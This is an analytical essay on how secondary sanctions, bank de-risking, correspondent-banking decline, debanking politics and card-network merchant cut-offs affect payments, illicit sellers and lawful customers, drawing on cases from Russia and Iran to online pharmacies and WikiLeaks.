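Many Chinese banks have little to lose from US secondary sanctions. After large banks stopped accepting yuan from Russian companies in April 2024, Russian businesses began to arrange payments through smaller ones, some in towns near the border, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. In Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*, the sanctions researcher Tom Keatinge calls this a "burner bank strategy", in which Russian trade moves to banks that don't need dollars and whose failure wouldn't hurt the rest of the Chinese economy. If the US sanctions one of these banks, its customers can move to another.

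Small banks couldn't take over all the business, because they lacked the staff and systems. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński describe other methods Russian importers used, such as setting up subsidiaries with bank accounts in third countries or paying middlemen with no visible link to Russia. Some used platforms that matched them with exporters who already held "clean" yuan in China. Others paid in cash, gold or cryptocurrency. Large companies had lawyers and accountants to find these routes, so small and medium-sized importers suffered most.

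Under the cheapest-route rule, we would expect a rich buyer to behave this way. Losing access to the large banks made imports slower and more expensive, but most goods were still worth buying. A factory that badly needs a lathe may pay a middleman 10 per cent extra, while a T-shirt shop may give up on the purchase.

Western governments have since begun to target the small banks. In January 2025 OFAC sanctioned Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan, which it accused of helping a Russian defence bank evade sanctions. In July 2025 the EU banned transactions with two rural banks in Chinese border towns. China retaliated with measures against two Lithuanian banks, so punishing even a minor bank can strain diplomatic relations.

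### New measures in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration maintained the threat of secondary sanctions related to Russia and sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, according to Mondaq's *Current State Of US Economic Sanctions Imposed In Response To Russia's Invasion* (2025). According to Holland & Knight's *New Cuba Sanctions, OFAC Targets Iranian Shadow Banking And Chinese Oil Terminal* (2026), it extended the method to Cuba in May 2026 with an order that included secondary measures against foreign banks.

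The largest recent US effort is against Iran. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026) describes how, in August, the Treasury brought Iran's aviation, digital-asset, gold, shipping and technology sectors under an existing order. OFAC can now sanction anyone it finds operating in one of those sectors, without proving a particular forbidden deal. Foreign banks that serve them risk losing their American accounts. On 28 August FinCEN also proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the five branches of Egypt's Banque Misr in the United Arab Emirates, accusing the branches of helping Iran.

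On 23 November OFAC sanctioned another 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* of 1 December 2026 reports that the Treasury identified about $14.7 billion in activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that might be linked to Iran's shadow banking network. The figure could mean that American monitoring has improved or that a lot of money is still getting past the sanctions.

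The EU once passed a law against secondary sanctions, but it now uses a similar technique, forbidding Europeans to deal with certain foreign firms that help Russia. On 16 November 2026 it froze the assets of 101 entities, including nearly 50 Russian banks and financial institutions and several companies in places like Hong Kong and the Emirates. A week later, the European Commission proposed a transaction ban on about 60 Russian banks, which would also lose access to Swift. Member states hoped to agree on it in December.

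### Whether the target changes its policy

The United States wanted banks' refusals to pressure Iran into accepting tighter limits on its nuclear programme and Russia into stopping its war in Ukraine. Secondary sanctions have been much less effective at achieving these goals than at getting banks to refuse business.

Iran stayed within the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for about a year after the United States withdrew. It then began to exceed them, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, when the deal allowed 3.67 per cent. Its oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day to a fraction of that, but recovered to around 1.5 million by 2024, nearly all of it going to China. In late 2026 Iran was still refusing to negotiate unless the United States lifted sanctions and met other conditions.

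The strongest evidence that sanctions can change policy comes from before 2018. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) measured the intensity of the sanctions over time and found that it peaked in 2011 and 2012, when the United States, Europe and the UN acted together. Iran elected a more conciliatory president in 2013 and signed the nuclear agreement in 2015. Sanctions probably contributed, but Washington also conceded that Iran could keep enriching some uranium. After 2018 Washington offered less and had fewer allies, so comparing the two periods doesn't show how much the banks' refusals mattered by themselves.

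Russia was still fighting in November 2026, although peace talks were under way. Simola (2026) concludes that sanctions have raised Russia's costs but aren't sufficient without continued support for Ukraine. Pressure on one target can also help another. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* of 16 November (2026) reports that Russia's oil-export revenue rose 25 per cent in September, to $17.7 billion, because the war in the Middle East had pushed up prices.

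Sanctions have changed the behaviour of some companies that trade with the target. A company can give up a minor market much more easily than a government can end a war. In November the EU removed Yusha Group, a Chinese textile manufacturer, from its sanctions list because the company had stopped the trade that put it there and promised not to sell sensitive goods to Russia.

### Other ways to pay

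Critics argue that the United States will lose this power if it uses it too often. Every threat gives banks and governments another reason to build payment systems that don't depend on dollars. Once such a system exists, the next country that Washington threatens can use it.

Russia has moved away from Western currencies. Ribakova reports that the share of its exports paid for in the currencies of "unfriendly" countries fell from 87 per cent in January 2022 to 18 per cent in December 2024. For imports, it fell from 67 to 18 per cent. About 90 per cent of Russia's trade with China is now in yuan or roubles. China has its own system for clearing yuan across borders, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43 per cent more than in 2023.

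But worldwide use of the dollar has declined little. In the Bank for International Settlements' survey of April 2025, the dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades, slightly more than in 2022. The yuan's share rose from 7 to 8.5 per cent. In late 2025 central banks held about 57 per cent of their reserves in dollars and 2 per cent in yuan. CHIPS, the main private system for clearing large dollar payments, handles about $1.8 trillion a day, roughly 20 times what China's CIPS handled in 2024.

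Switching away from the dollar also has drawbacks. In 2023 Russian exporters held about $40 billion worth of rupees from oil sales in Indian banks and couldn't easily spend them, although they have since used most of this money. China restricts how yuan can leave the country, and Russia has run short of yuan when new sanctions caused alarm. For these reasons Ribakova thinks the power of financial sanctions is "very much intact".

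Worldwide shares aren't decisive, however, because a sanctioned country needs to replace the dollar only in its own trade. Russia's trade with China in 2024 was worth about 1 per cent of what passed through CIPS. The system could easily have handled that trade, but large Chinese banks still refused yuan from Russia because they weren't safe from American punishment. A separate payment system can't protect a bank from that punishment if the bank also needs dollars.

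The critics have a stronger case for banks that Washington has already cut off. Mondaq warns that as more banks are sanctioned, they can more easily do business with one another. VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, has been on the American sanctions list since February 2022. It had already lost its dollar accounts, so the United States had little left to threaten it with when OFAC sanctioned it again on 14 September 2026, this time for helping Iran. Fakti.bg's *US tightens noose around Russia with new sanctions* reports OFAC's allegation that over the previous year VTB had opened correspondent relationships with sanctioned Iranian banks, handled transactions worth billions of dollars and helped create a rouble-rial payment system.

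## Over-compliance and the refusal of lawful customers

VTB had little left to lose, but most banks depend on their dollar accounts and their good standing with regulators. To protect these, they often turn away customers they could lawfully serve, because serving them might lead to a penalty. This is called over-compliance. Refusing a whole class of customers or a whole country, instead of judging each case, is called de-risking.

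### Why a bank refuses a customer who is almost certainly honest

A bank that cares only about profit will keep a customer if

*m > c + p × F*

where *m* is the yearly margin on the account, *c* is the cost of checking the customer, *p* is the chance that the customer involves the bank in a violation that the authorities punish, and *F* is the penalty.

In an invented example, a small importer earns the bank $500 a year and costs $300 a year to check. The account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $10 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $1,000. The bank therefore expects to lose $800 a year and closes the account, although 9,999 out of 10,000 such customers would never lead to a penalty.

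If the bank has 1,000 customers like this, it expects to lose $800,000 a year on them and has good reason to drop them all, even though in nine years out of ten none of them would have led to a penalty.

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a bank that follows certain steps won't be punished if a customer turns out to be a criminal. It is one of several changes that could keep the importer's account open.

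| Change | Bank's expected yearly result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$800 | Refuse |
| The same checks cost nothing | −$500 | Refuse |
| A safe harbour removes half the expected penalty | −$300 | Refuse |
| Another $50 of checks cuts the risk to 1 in 100,000 | +$50 | Keep |
| The penalty falls to $1 million | +$100 | Keep |
| A safe harbour removes the whole penalty | +$200 | Keep |

Cheaper checks can't save the account by themselves, because the expected penalty alone is twice the margin. More accurate checks can.

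Lower penalties also reduce refusals, but if they are too low, the bank has no reason to check its customers. Suppose the risk is 1 in 2,000 if the bank skips the checks. With a penalty above $2 million, the bank refuses the importer. Between $750,000 and $2 million, it checks the importer and keeps the account. Below $750,000, it keeps the account without checking. Takáts found a similar middle range in his model of suspicious activity reports.

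The importer could offer to pay another $900 a year in fees. But a bank that raises its prices may drive away its honest customers first, as Hamdani warned.

The bank's calculation also leaves out what the importer loses. If the importer would earn $5,000 a year less without an account, the bank saves $800 by causing a much larger loss. The Business Times' *The cost of keeping Hong Kong and Singapore financially open* makes the same point about whole cities, arguing that banks can withdraw from business that is costly to verify, but the financial centre bears the impact.

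Nobody publishes a figure for *p*, and banks may overestimate it. In a 2016 fact sheet, American regulators said that banks corrected, without any penalty, about 95 per cent of the compliance failings that examiners found. The largest fines usually follow years of neglect, as at TD Bank, rather than a single honest mistake.

But the worst penalties can destroy a bank. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed to cut the Latvian bank ABLV off from American correspondent accounts, accusing it of making money laundering part of its business. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Ten days after the announcement, the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail, according to EnterpriseAM's *How correspondent banking works* (2026). FinCEN had not yet imposed the measure. A manager who remembers ABLV may refuse a risky customer even when the expected profit is slightly positive.

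### The decline of correspondent banking

A correspondent bank faces the same choice about the foreign banks it serves, and it also has to worry about those banks' customers. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, uses Swift records to count active correspondents, meaning foreign banks that exchange payment messages with a given country. It counts a bank once for each pair of countries the bank connects. The total fell in every region between 2011 and 2022 (CPMI, 2023).

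| Region | Change, all currencies | Change, dollars only |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | −49.9% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% |
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% |
| Europe outside Eastern Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% |

Weak controls can't be the only reason for the losses, since the richer half of Europe lost the same share of its correspondents as Africa. But at the end of 2022, the average country in that part of Europe still had direct links with 83 other countries, compared with 24 in Africa and 13 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Small islands lost the largest shares of their correspondents, with the Caribbean down 52 per cent and Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Vanuatu, down 63 per cent.

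A country can lose correspondent banks without losing payments. Albania lost 43 per cent of its foreign counterparties over the same period, while the value of its payments more than doubled. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that countries rarely lost all access. Most could still be reached through a longer chain of banks. In eight developing economies that the World Bank surveyed, local banks coped with fewer and sometimes more expensive relationships.

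To explain why the correspondents had left, Rice and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of banks gave a change of business strategy as a reason for ending relationships. About a third said that relationships were no longer profitable or cost-effective, because of the required checks or for other economic reasons, and 22 per cent mentioned compliance and reputation. The effect of regulation can't be separated from ordinary profitability in these answers, because the required checks are a cost of regulation that also lowers profits.

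Their comparison of countries offers slightly stronger evidence. Countries that FATF had repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondent banks, after allowing for growth, trade and corruption. A short spell on FATF's monitoring list had a weak effect, if any, and years under American sanctions didn't have the expected effect. Slow growth and corruption were also associated with larger losses. So regulation probably drove some banks away, but the authors call their analysis preliminary, and a country that FATF lists repeatedly may have other problems that deter banks.

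### Lost exports

The best evidence of harm comes from exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) asked local banks when they had lost correspondent banks. They compared exporters that depended on those local banks with similar exporters, in the same industry and country, whose banks hadn't yet lost any. Under their main method, the two groups' exports had followed similar trends before the loss, so a later gap is probably due to it. Under a second method, they found small differences even before the loss.

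*The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a newspaper column by two of the researchers, gives updated results. When a firm's main bank lost a correspondent, the firm's chance of still exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and 19.8 points after four years. By then its export revenue was 57 per cent lower than that of similar firms. Small and young firms suffered most, since they found it hardest to switch banks. Some firms made up for the loss by selling more at home, but others laid off staff or closed.

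The size of the effect is less certain. In the 2023 version, which compared whole towns, the chance of exporting fell by 35.2 percentage points after four years. Both versions suggest that losing a correspondent bank can do lasting damage to firms that have done nothing wrong.

The comparison measures what happened after correspondents left, whatever their reason for leaving. Borchert and colleagues rely partly on timing to link the departures to regulation. After BNP Paribas's huge fine in June 2014, correspondent banking became steadily more concentrated. They also surveyed 91 local banks in 28 countries. Of these, 37 per cent said the main problem was too little business to justify the cost of extra checks, and 32 per cent blamed stricter enforcement. Only 3 per cent blamed weaker demand from their own customers.

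This is good evidence that customers had not simply stopped needing the service. But the survey asked the banks that had lost correspondents, not the correspondents, and a bank may prefer to blame regulators rather than its own poor controls. The most common answer also describes a combination of regulation and low profit, so a bank with more business could have kept its correspondents under the same rules.

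### Remittances, aid and medicine

Money sent by relatives abroad equals 25 per cent of Somalia's GDP, according to the head of the Somali Bankers Association, quoted in an article from *The Banker* reposted by Raffo (2023). Most of it goes through money transmitters. These firms collect cash from migrants, deposit it in a bank, and pay the family through an agent in Somalia, so they need a bank even when neither the sender nor the family does.

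In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money transmitters that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil, the largest of these firms serving Somalia, won a court injunction and then a settlement that gave it until the following year to make other arrangements. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, also closed its accounts for Somali transmitters.

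The US Government Accountability Office interviewed 12 money transmitters for a 2018 report on remittances to Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them in the previous ten years, and nine had used other ways to move money, such as cash couriers. Some banks said they had closed accounts because the checks needed to avoid fines cost too much. But Treasury officials saw no sign that remittances had fallen or become more expensive.

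The closures therefore seem to have moved money out of banks more than they stopped it from being sent. That is bad for the transmitters, who have to guard suitcases of cash, and for investigators, who can't trace it. Twelve interviews can't show how many of these accounts the banks would have closed anyway because the accounts earned them so little.

Charities have the same trouble, especially when they work in war zones. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of non-profit groups, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37 per cent, about 6 per cent had lost an account, and some 42 per cent said they sometimes carried cash instead. The survey does not show why the banks acted, and a charity that sends a few irregular payments to Syria would be expensive for a bank to serve even under mild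 rules.

Many banks also refused payments for medicine for Iran that American sanctions exempted, as INSTEX's history shows, and some suppliers withdrew too. After the sanctions returned in 2018, the Swedish company Mölnlycke stopped supplying Iran with special dressings for patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister at the slightest touch. Human Rights Watch described their case in a 2019 report and blamed banks' fear of penalties for much of the difficulty in paying for medical imports. It is harder to say how much of Iran's wider medicine shortage came from such refusals, because lower oil sales had also left the country short of foreign currency and its own officials had mismanaged some imports.

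### Exemptions, guidance and safe harbours

On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. Before then, an aid group that paid a port fee to a sanctioned official might have broken the law. The resolution covers payments and goods needed for aid or basic human needs, and protects the banks that handle the money as well as the UN agencies and charities that send it. The US Treasury added similar exemptions to many of its sanctions programmes within two weeks. In 2024 the Council made the exemption permanent for its sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida, where it would otherwise have expired.

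In the formula, an exemption reduces *p* but leaves *c* almost unchanged. A bank still has to establish that a payment is for aid, that the charity is genuine, and that no other country's sanctions forbid the transfer. If it earns $500 a year from a charity and spends $700 on these checks, it will refuse the charity even with no risk of a penalty. Aid groups welcomed the resolution but still report delayed and refused transfers. Their reports don't measure whether refusals have become less common, so the resolution may have helped without solving the problem.

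Switzerland tried a more direct approach for Iran. Under a 2020 arrangement with the United States, exporters of food and medicine gave the Swiss government detailed information about their business partners and payments. In return, the US Treasury assured the exporters' banks that the payments complied with American law. The trial payment covered €2.3 million of medicines for cancer and organ-transplant patients. This is close to a full safe harbour, but it requires so much paperwork that it suits a large drug company better than a small charity.

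Guidance is cheaper but probably less effective. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, drew up a plan to slow the loss of correspondents, partly by clarifying what regulators expected. The international parts of the plan were largely in place by late 2018, according to the FSB (2018), but the number of active correspondents had still fallen by 4.1 per cent in 2017. The CPMI figures show further falls in every region every year from 2018 to 2022. The decline might have been faster without the plan, but guidance clearly didn't reverse it. Telling banks that regulators don't expect perfection has little effect if prosecutors can still fine them billions.

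An American law of 2021 created a true but very narrow safe harbour. If the police ask a bank in writing to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it, the bank isn't liable under anti-money-laundering rules for doing so. The law gives a bank no such protection for serving an importer or a charity that the police have no interest in.

A broader safe harbour would have to specify which checks are enough, and criminals could then prepare for those checks, as Citibank's telemarketers did when they knew which calls the bank would review. Regulators could reduce this danger by changing the requirements often, but each change would make firms less certain of their protection and make the checks more expensive.

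### Operation Choke Point

In the United States, the argument over refused customers has been mostly political. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants, and issued more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million. The department alleged that the bank had let a processor handle about $2.4 billion in payments despite clear signs of fraud, and had earned about $850,000 in fees.

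Officials said they were pursuing fraud and that banks remained free to serve lawful businesses. The department's internal ethics office reviewed the operation in 2015 and found that department lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders.

Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee had reached the opposite conclusion in May 2014, arguing that the department was using fraud law to force banks to drop legal businesses it disliked, especially payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. Their evidence included a list published in 2011 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. The list named types of merchant that regulators associated with high risk, including gun and tobacco sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew it in July 2014, saying that people had misread it as a ban.

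The FDIC's inspector general found in 2015 that the agency had played only a small part in the operation. But he found that some senior officials were hostile to payday lending, and that the agency had given banks the impression it wanted them to avoid the business. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over and called it misguided.

Both accounts could be largely true, because a bank may drop customers without an order from officials. A subpoena or an examiner's remark raises the bank's estimate of *p*. A payday lender that brings the bank $5,000 a year is then not worth the risk, even if the official was thinking only of fraud.

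*Defunding Controversial Industries*, by Sachdeva, Silva, Slutzky and Xu, uses regulators' loan records to study the operation's effects. The banks it targeted lent less to the affected industries and ended relationships with some of the firms. But the firms borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and their performance didn't noticeably suffer. The cheapest-route rule would predict this when only some banks come under pressure. However, the records cover only fairly large loans, so they could miss a small shop that lost its only bank account.

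### The debanking dispute since 2020

The complaint returned under the name "debanking". Crypto companies said regulators under President Biden had repeated Operation Choke Point against them. The FDIC had asked more than 20 banks to pause or hold back from crypto-related activities, according to letters it later had to release. These letters mostly concerned services the banks themselves wanted to offer, so they are stronger evidence of official pressure than of closed accounts. Conservative and religious groups also said banks had dropped them for their beliefs.

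The first Trump administration tried to force large banks to give all lawful customers fair access to their services. In the administration's final weeks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a rule requiring this, but the Biden administration soon put it on hold, according to Covington's *Executive order raises temperature on debanking issues* (2025).

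On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed a broader executive order on "fair banking". It told regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). It also told them to look for banks with past or current policies of "politicized or unlawful debanking" and take action against them, which could include fines. Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices* adds that regulators must refer cases of unlawful religion-based debanking to the Attorney General.

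The OCC and the FDIC made the first part a binding rule on 7 April 2026, effective 9 June. Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026) explains that examiners can no longer criticise a bank or press it to close accounts over a risk to its public image that isn't clearly and directly related to its condition. One of the agencies' reasons, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC codify the prohibition on the use of reputation risk*, is that reputation risk does not predict bank failures. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February.

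ABLV's depositors fled after news that the bank was accused of money laundering and would likely lose its dollar accounts. Examiners can still raise dangers like those, so ABLV's collapse need not contradict the agencies.

The rule restricts regulators, so it should help customers whom banks dropped because an examiner disliked them. It won't help the importer in the example, because the bank's $800 expected loss doesn't come from reputational risk. The executive order could do more, since it makes refusal costly too. The bank would keep the importer's account if it expected closing it to cost more than $800 in fines or legal fees. But the order targets refusals based on politics, religion or a lawful line of business. A bank can still close an account because it is unprofitable or looks like a money-laundering risk, and it will now take more care to record that reason.

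Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle. A bank that has filed a suspicious activity report can't tell the customer, so it may close the account without giving a reason. A gun dealer whose account was closed this way could reasonably suspect a political motive, and the bank couldn't legally produce the report to disprove it.

Banks now risk punishment for wrongly refusing customers as well as for serving those they should have turned away. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Amid debanking drama, banks try to say ‘no’, safely*, calls the ability to refuse a customer a basic risk-management tool that has become "a political football". Banks still turn customers away. Ryan (2026), in *Banks are derisking balance sheets, cutting crypto, exclusive survey finds*, reports that in a 2026 American Banker survey, financial institutions seeking to reduce their exposure were most worried about digital assets,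 even though crypto firms had been among the loudest critics of debanking.

Government policy also still encourages some refusals. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported in June that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months. Experts thought the banks were responding to the administration's restrictive immigration policies. If the experts are right, FinCEN's November proposal to let banks ask about a company owner's immigration status could lead to more closures, including those of accounts held by people who are in the country legally.

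## Cutting merchants off from card payments

Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with merchants directly. They work through the merchant's acquirer, the bank that handles its card sales, and hold the acquirer responsible for what the merchant sells. A merchant that loses its acquirer can usually look for another, but if Visa or Mastercard objects to the merchant, every acquirer has a reason to turn it away.

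### How a network removes a merchant

An acquirer gives each merchant a four-digit code for its line of business, such as 5912 for a pharmacy, and issuers can decline payments based on that code. Some codes also create extra duties for acquirers. Visa (2023) labels a line of business "High Integrity Risk" if it is legal but likely to attract illegal sales without proper controls. Visa requires acquirers to register these merchants and certify every quarter that they comply with the law. According to G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, an acquirer that takes on such merchants without registering can face fines of up to $100,000 a month.

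A dishonest merchant can use the wrong code, so the networks also need outside evidence. For example, a watchmaker that finds a website selling copies of its watches can buy one by card and send the details to the network, which traces the payment to the website's acquirer and merchant account. Police, trade groups and cardholders can complain too.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) gives the acquirer five business days to respond to a notice, or two if the police or another government body raised the case. The acquirer must hand over the merchant's application, contract and sales figures, and explain how it will fix the problem. If Mastercard finds a violation, it can charge the acquirer $200,000 per merchant. An acquirer that can show the sales began less than 80 days before the notice may pay $2,500 a day instead.

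Mastercard may waive the charge if the acquirer found and stopped the sales first. If Mastercard found them and the acquirer stopped them within two business days, the charge may fall to $150,000, or to $50,000 if the acquirer already used an approved monitoring firm. After two business days, these discounts no longer apply. An acquirer that earns $4,000 a year from a shop therefore has little reason to spend a week finding out whether a complaint is fair.

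When an acquirer drops a merchant over a suspected violation, it has five days to add the merchant to MATCH, a shared list of terminated merchants. Other acquirers must search the list before they sign a merchant. The search goes back five years and compares the names, addresses and phone numbers of both the company and its owners. It also finds names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". An acquirer may still sign a listed merchant, but it can't claim it had no warning. A seller can get past the search by forming a new company and naming someone else as its owner, much as North Korean programmers get past employers' checks.

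### Why banks were a better target than websites

The best evidence that a cut-off can hurt an illegal trade comes from spam email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from three months of spam and identified sites selling medicines, counterfeit software and fake luxury goods. Most of the sites belonged to affiliate programmes, in which a sponsor supplies the website, goods and payment processing, and independent advertisers bring in customers for a commission.

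The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 received card authorisation, revealing the acquirer. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods advertised in the spam. That share reflects spam volume, not sales value, so a programme that sold a lot with little spam would barely affect it.

The sellers' domains were concentrated too, with almost 40 per cent registered through a single Russian domain registrar. But a seller could replace a domain far more easily than it could replace a bank.

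| What the seller loses | Possible replacements | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 registrars | Under $1 each in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | Thousands of providers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Merchant account | The few banks willing to take high-risk sellers | Days or weeks, plus any money the old bank keeps |

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks on a short blacklist. A few test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. But an honest online pharmacy with an account at one of those banks would also lose its American customers.

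### What complaints achieved

At the time of the 2011 study, few concerted efforts to cut merchants off were under way, and the researchers lacked the data to test whether one would work. But brand owners and the card networks were already agreeing on quicker ways to handle complaints, and in November 2011 a large software company began a campaign against sellers of counterfeit copies. It targeted every programme it could find and complained again whenever a seller opened a new account.

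McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programmes over two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 purchases and completed 429, through 30 banks. They learned the dates of about 170 complaints by brand owners. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days.

The researchers then looked at what sellers did after an account went out of use, with or without a complaint.

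| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Never succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but it is less clear whether they drove sellers out of business. Software purchases stopped after 38 per cent of the accounts with complaints and 18 per cent of those without. For medicines, the figures were 13 per cent with complaints and 18 per cent without. The complaints seem to have put some software sellers out of business, but mostly forced pharmacies to change banks.

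The software result rests on only 16 accounts, and other events at the time may also have affected it. One of the sellers' main banks, in Latvia, was caught up in a banking crisis that month, and Visa had tightened its rules in June. Some sellers had also learned to spot test buyers, so a refused order didn't always mean a seller had shut down. But the sellers' messages support the researchers' reading. One programme, OEMPay, told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. On a Russian-language forum, someone reported that all the counterfeit-software programmes had shut, though at least two survived.

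Moving to a new bank was expensive even for sellers who managed it. High-risk merchants commonly have to let their acquirer hold back 10 per cent of their revenue for three to six months, in case customers demand refunds. A pharmacy that took $2 million a month could have $1.2 million held back and lose all of it when the bank dropped it. McCoy and colleagues say such losses often exceeded $1 million, whereas a test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. An advertiser for the pharmacies complained in March 2012 that Visa was "burning us with napalm". The researchers had no access to the sellers' accounts, so nobody knows how much total revenue the campaign destroyed.

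### How the sellers adapted

Two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products from their shops. They went on selling counterfeits of brands whose owners had not complained. Some pharmacies tried the same approach by replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent, whose name many customers wouldn't have recognised.

Other sellers tried to keep test buyers out. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and some asked for a driving licence or a prescription. This put off genuine customers too. After one programme began demanding photo identification, an advertiser said only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through.

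Sellers also lied about what they sold. Almost 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments had the right merchant code in 2010, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 per cent had the wrong one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. These arrangements broke so many rules that banks often closed them as soon as they noticed, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

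Finally, some sellers gave up on cards and offered Western Union, direct bank payments, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. By all accounts, this failed for counterfeit software. A money launderer can switch to the next-cheapest route alone, but a shop has to persuade its customers to switch too. At one large online pharmacy, cards had brought in more than 95 per cent of revenue.

### Online gambling after 2006

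In October 2006 the United States passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA), which made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payments for unlawful online bets. The act also required regulators to make banks and card networks block those payments.

The law had a large effect at first. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, earned about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost more than half their value in a day, and it stopped taking American players as soon as the law took effect. In January 2007 prosecutors charged the founders of Neteller, a payment firm that many gamblers used, and Neteller also left the American market.

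But PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and took over much of the business. According to an indictment made public in April 2011, they and a smaller rival first used false merchant codes to get card payments approved. As card issuers got better at detecting the codes, the companies relied more on processors that debited players' bank accounts on behalf of invented shops selling things like golf balls and jewellery. Prosecutors also alleged that the companies' associates won over a small bank in Utah with a $10 million investment.

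The regulators' rules made this easier. Banks had to comply from June 2010, and they could block card payments that carried the gambling code. Direct debits had no such code, and the rules required much less of the banks that handled them. Under the cheapest-route rule, we would expect gambling money to move to direct debits.

PokerStars and Full Tilt kept offering real-money games to Americans despite the payment rules, and stopped only after the 2011 indictment. Prosecutors charged 11 people, seized the companies' web addresses and restrained more than 75 bank accounts. In 2012 PokerStars agreed to pay $731 million in a settlement, without admitting wrongdoing, and part of the money went to repay Full Tilt's players. The prosecutions removed the largest companies, but other offshore sites still take American bets. The payment rules had helped the prosecutors, because the disguised payments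 gave them evidence of bank fraud, a more serious charge than illegal gambling.

### WikiLeaks, adult sites and video games

The networks can use the same power against merchants that no court has found to have broken the law. In late November 2010 the website WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Within about ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called WikiLeaks' conduct illegal, but no court had ruled on the question, and the Treasury later said it lacked the evidence to impose sanctions on WikiLeaks.

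WikiLeaks claimed in October 2011 that the blockade had cost it 95 per cent of its revenue. Donations would probably have fallen anyway as the publicity faded, but a drop that large suggests that few donors found another way to pay. In April 2013, more than two years after WikiLeaks most needed the money, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract by cutting off the firm that collected the donations.

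The case for acting without a court was stronger in December 2020, when a *New York Times* column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub. Mastercard and Visa cut the site off within a week, and Mastercard said its own investigation had found illegal material. Pornhub then deleted millions of videos from unverified users, well over half its library. Victims had asked the site for years to take down videos of their abuse. But performers who sold lawful videos there lost income. In 2021 Mastercard began requiring adult sites to verify the age and identity of everyone shown and to review material before publishing it. The American Civil Liberties Union later complained to the Federal Trade Commission that these rules harmed lawful sex workers.

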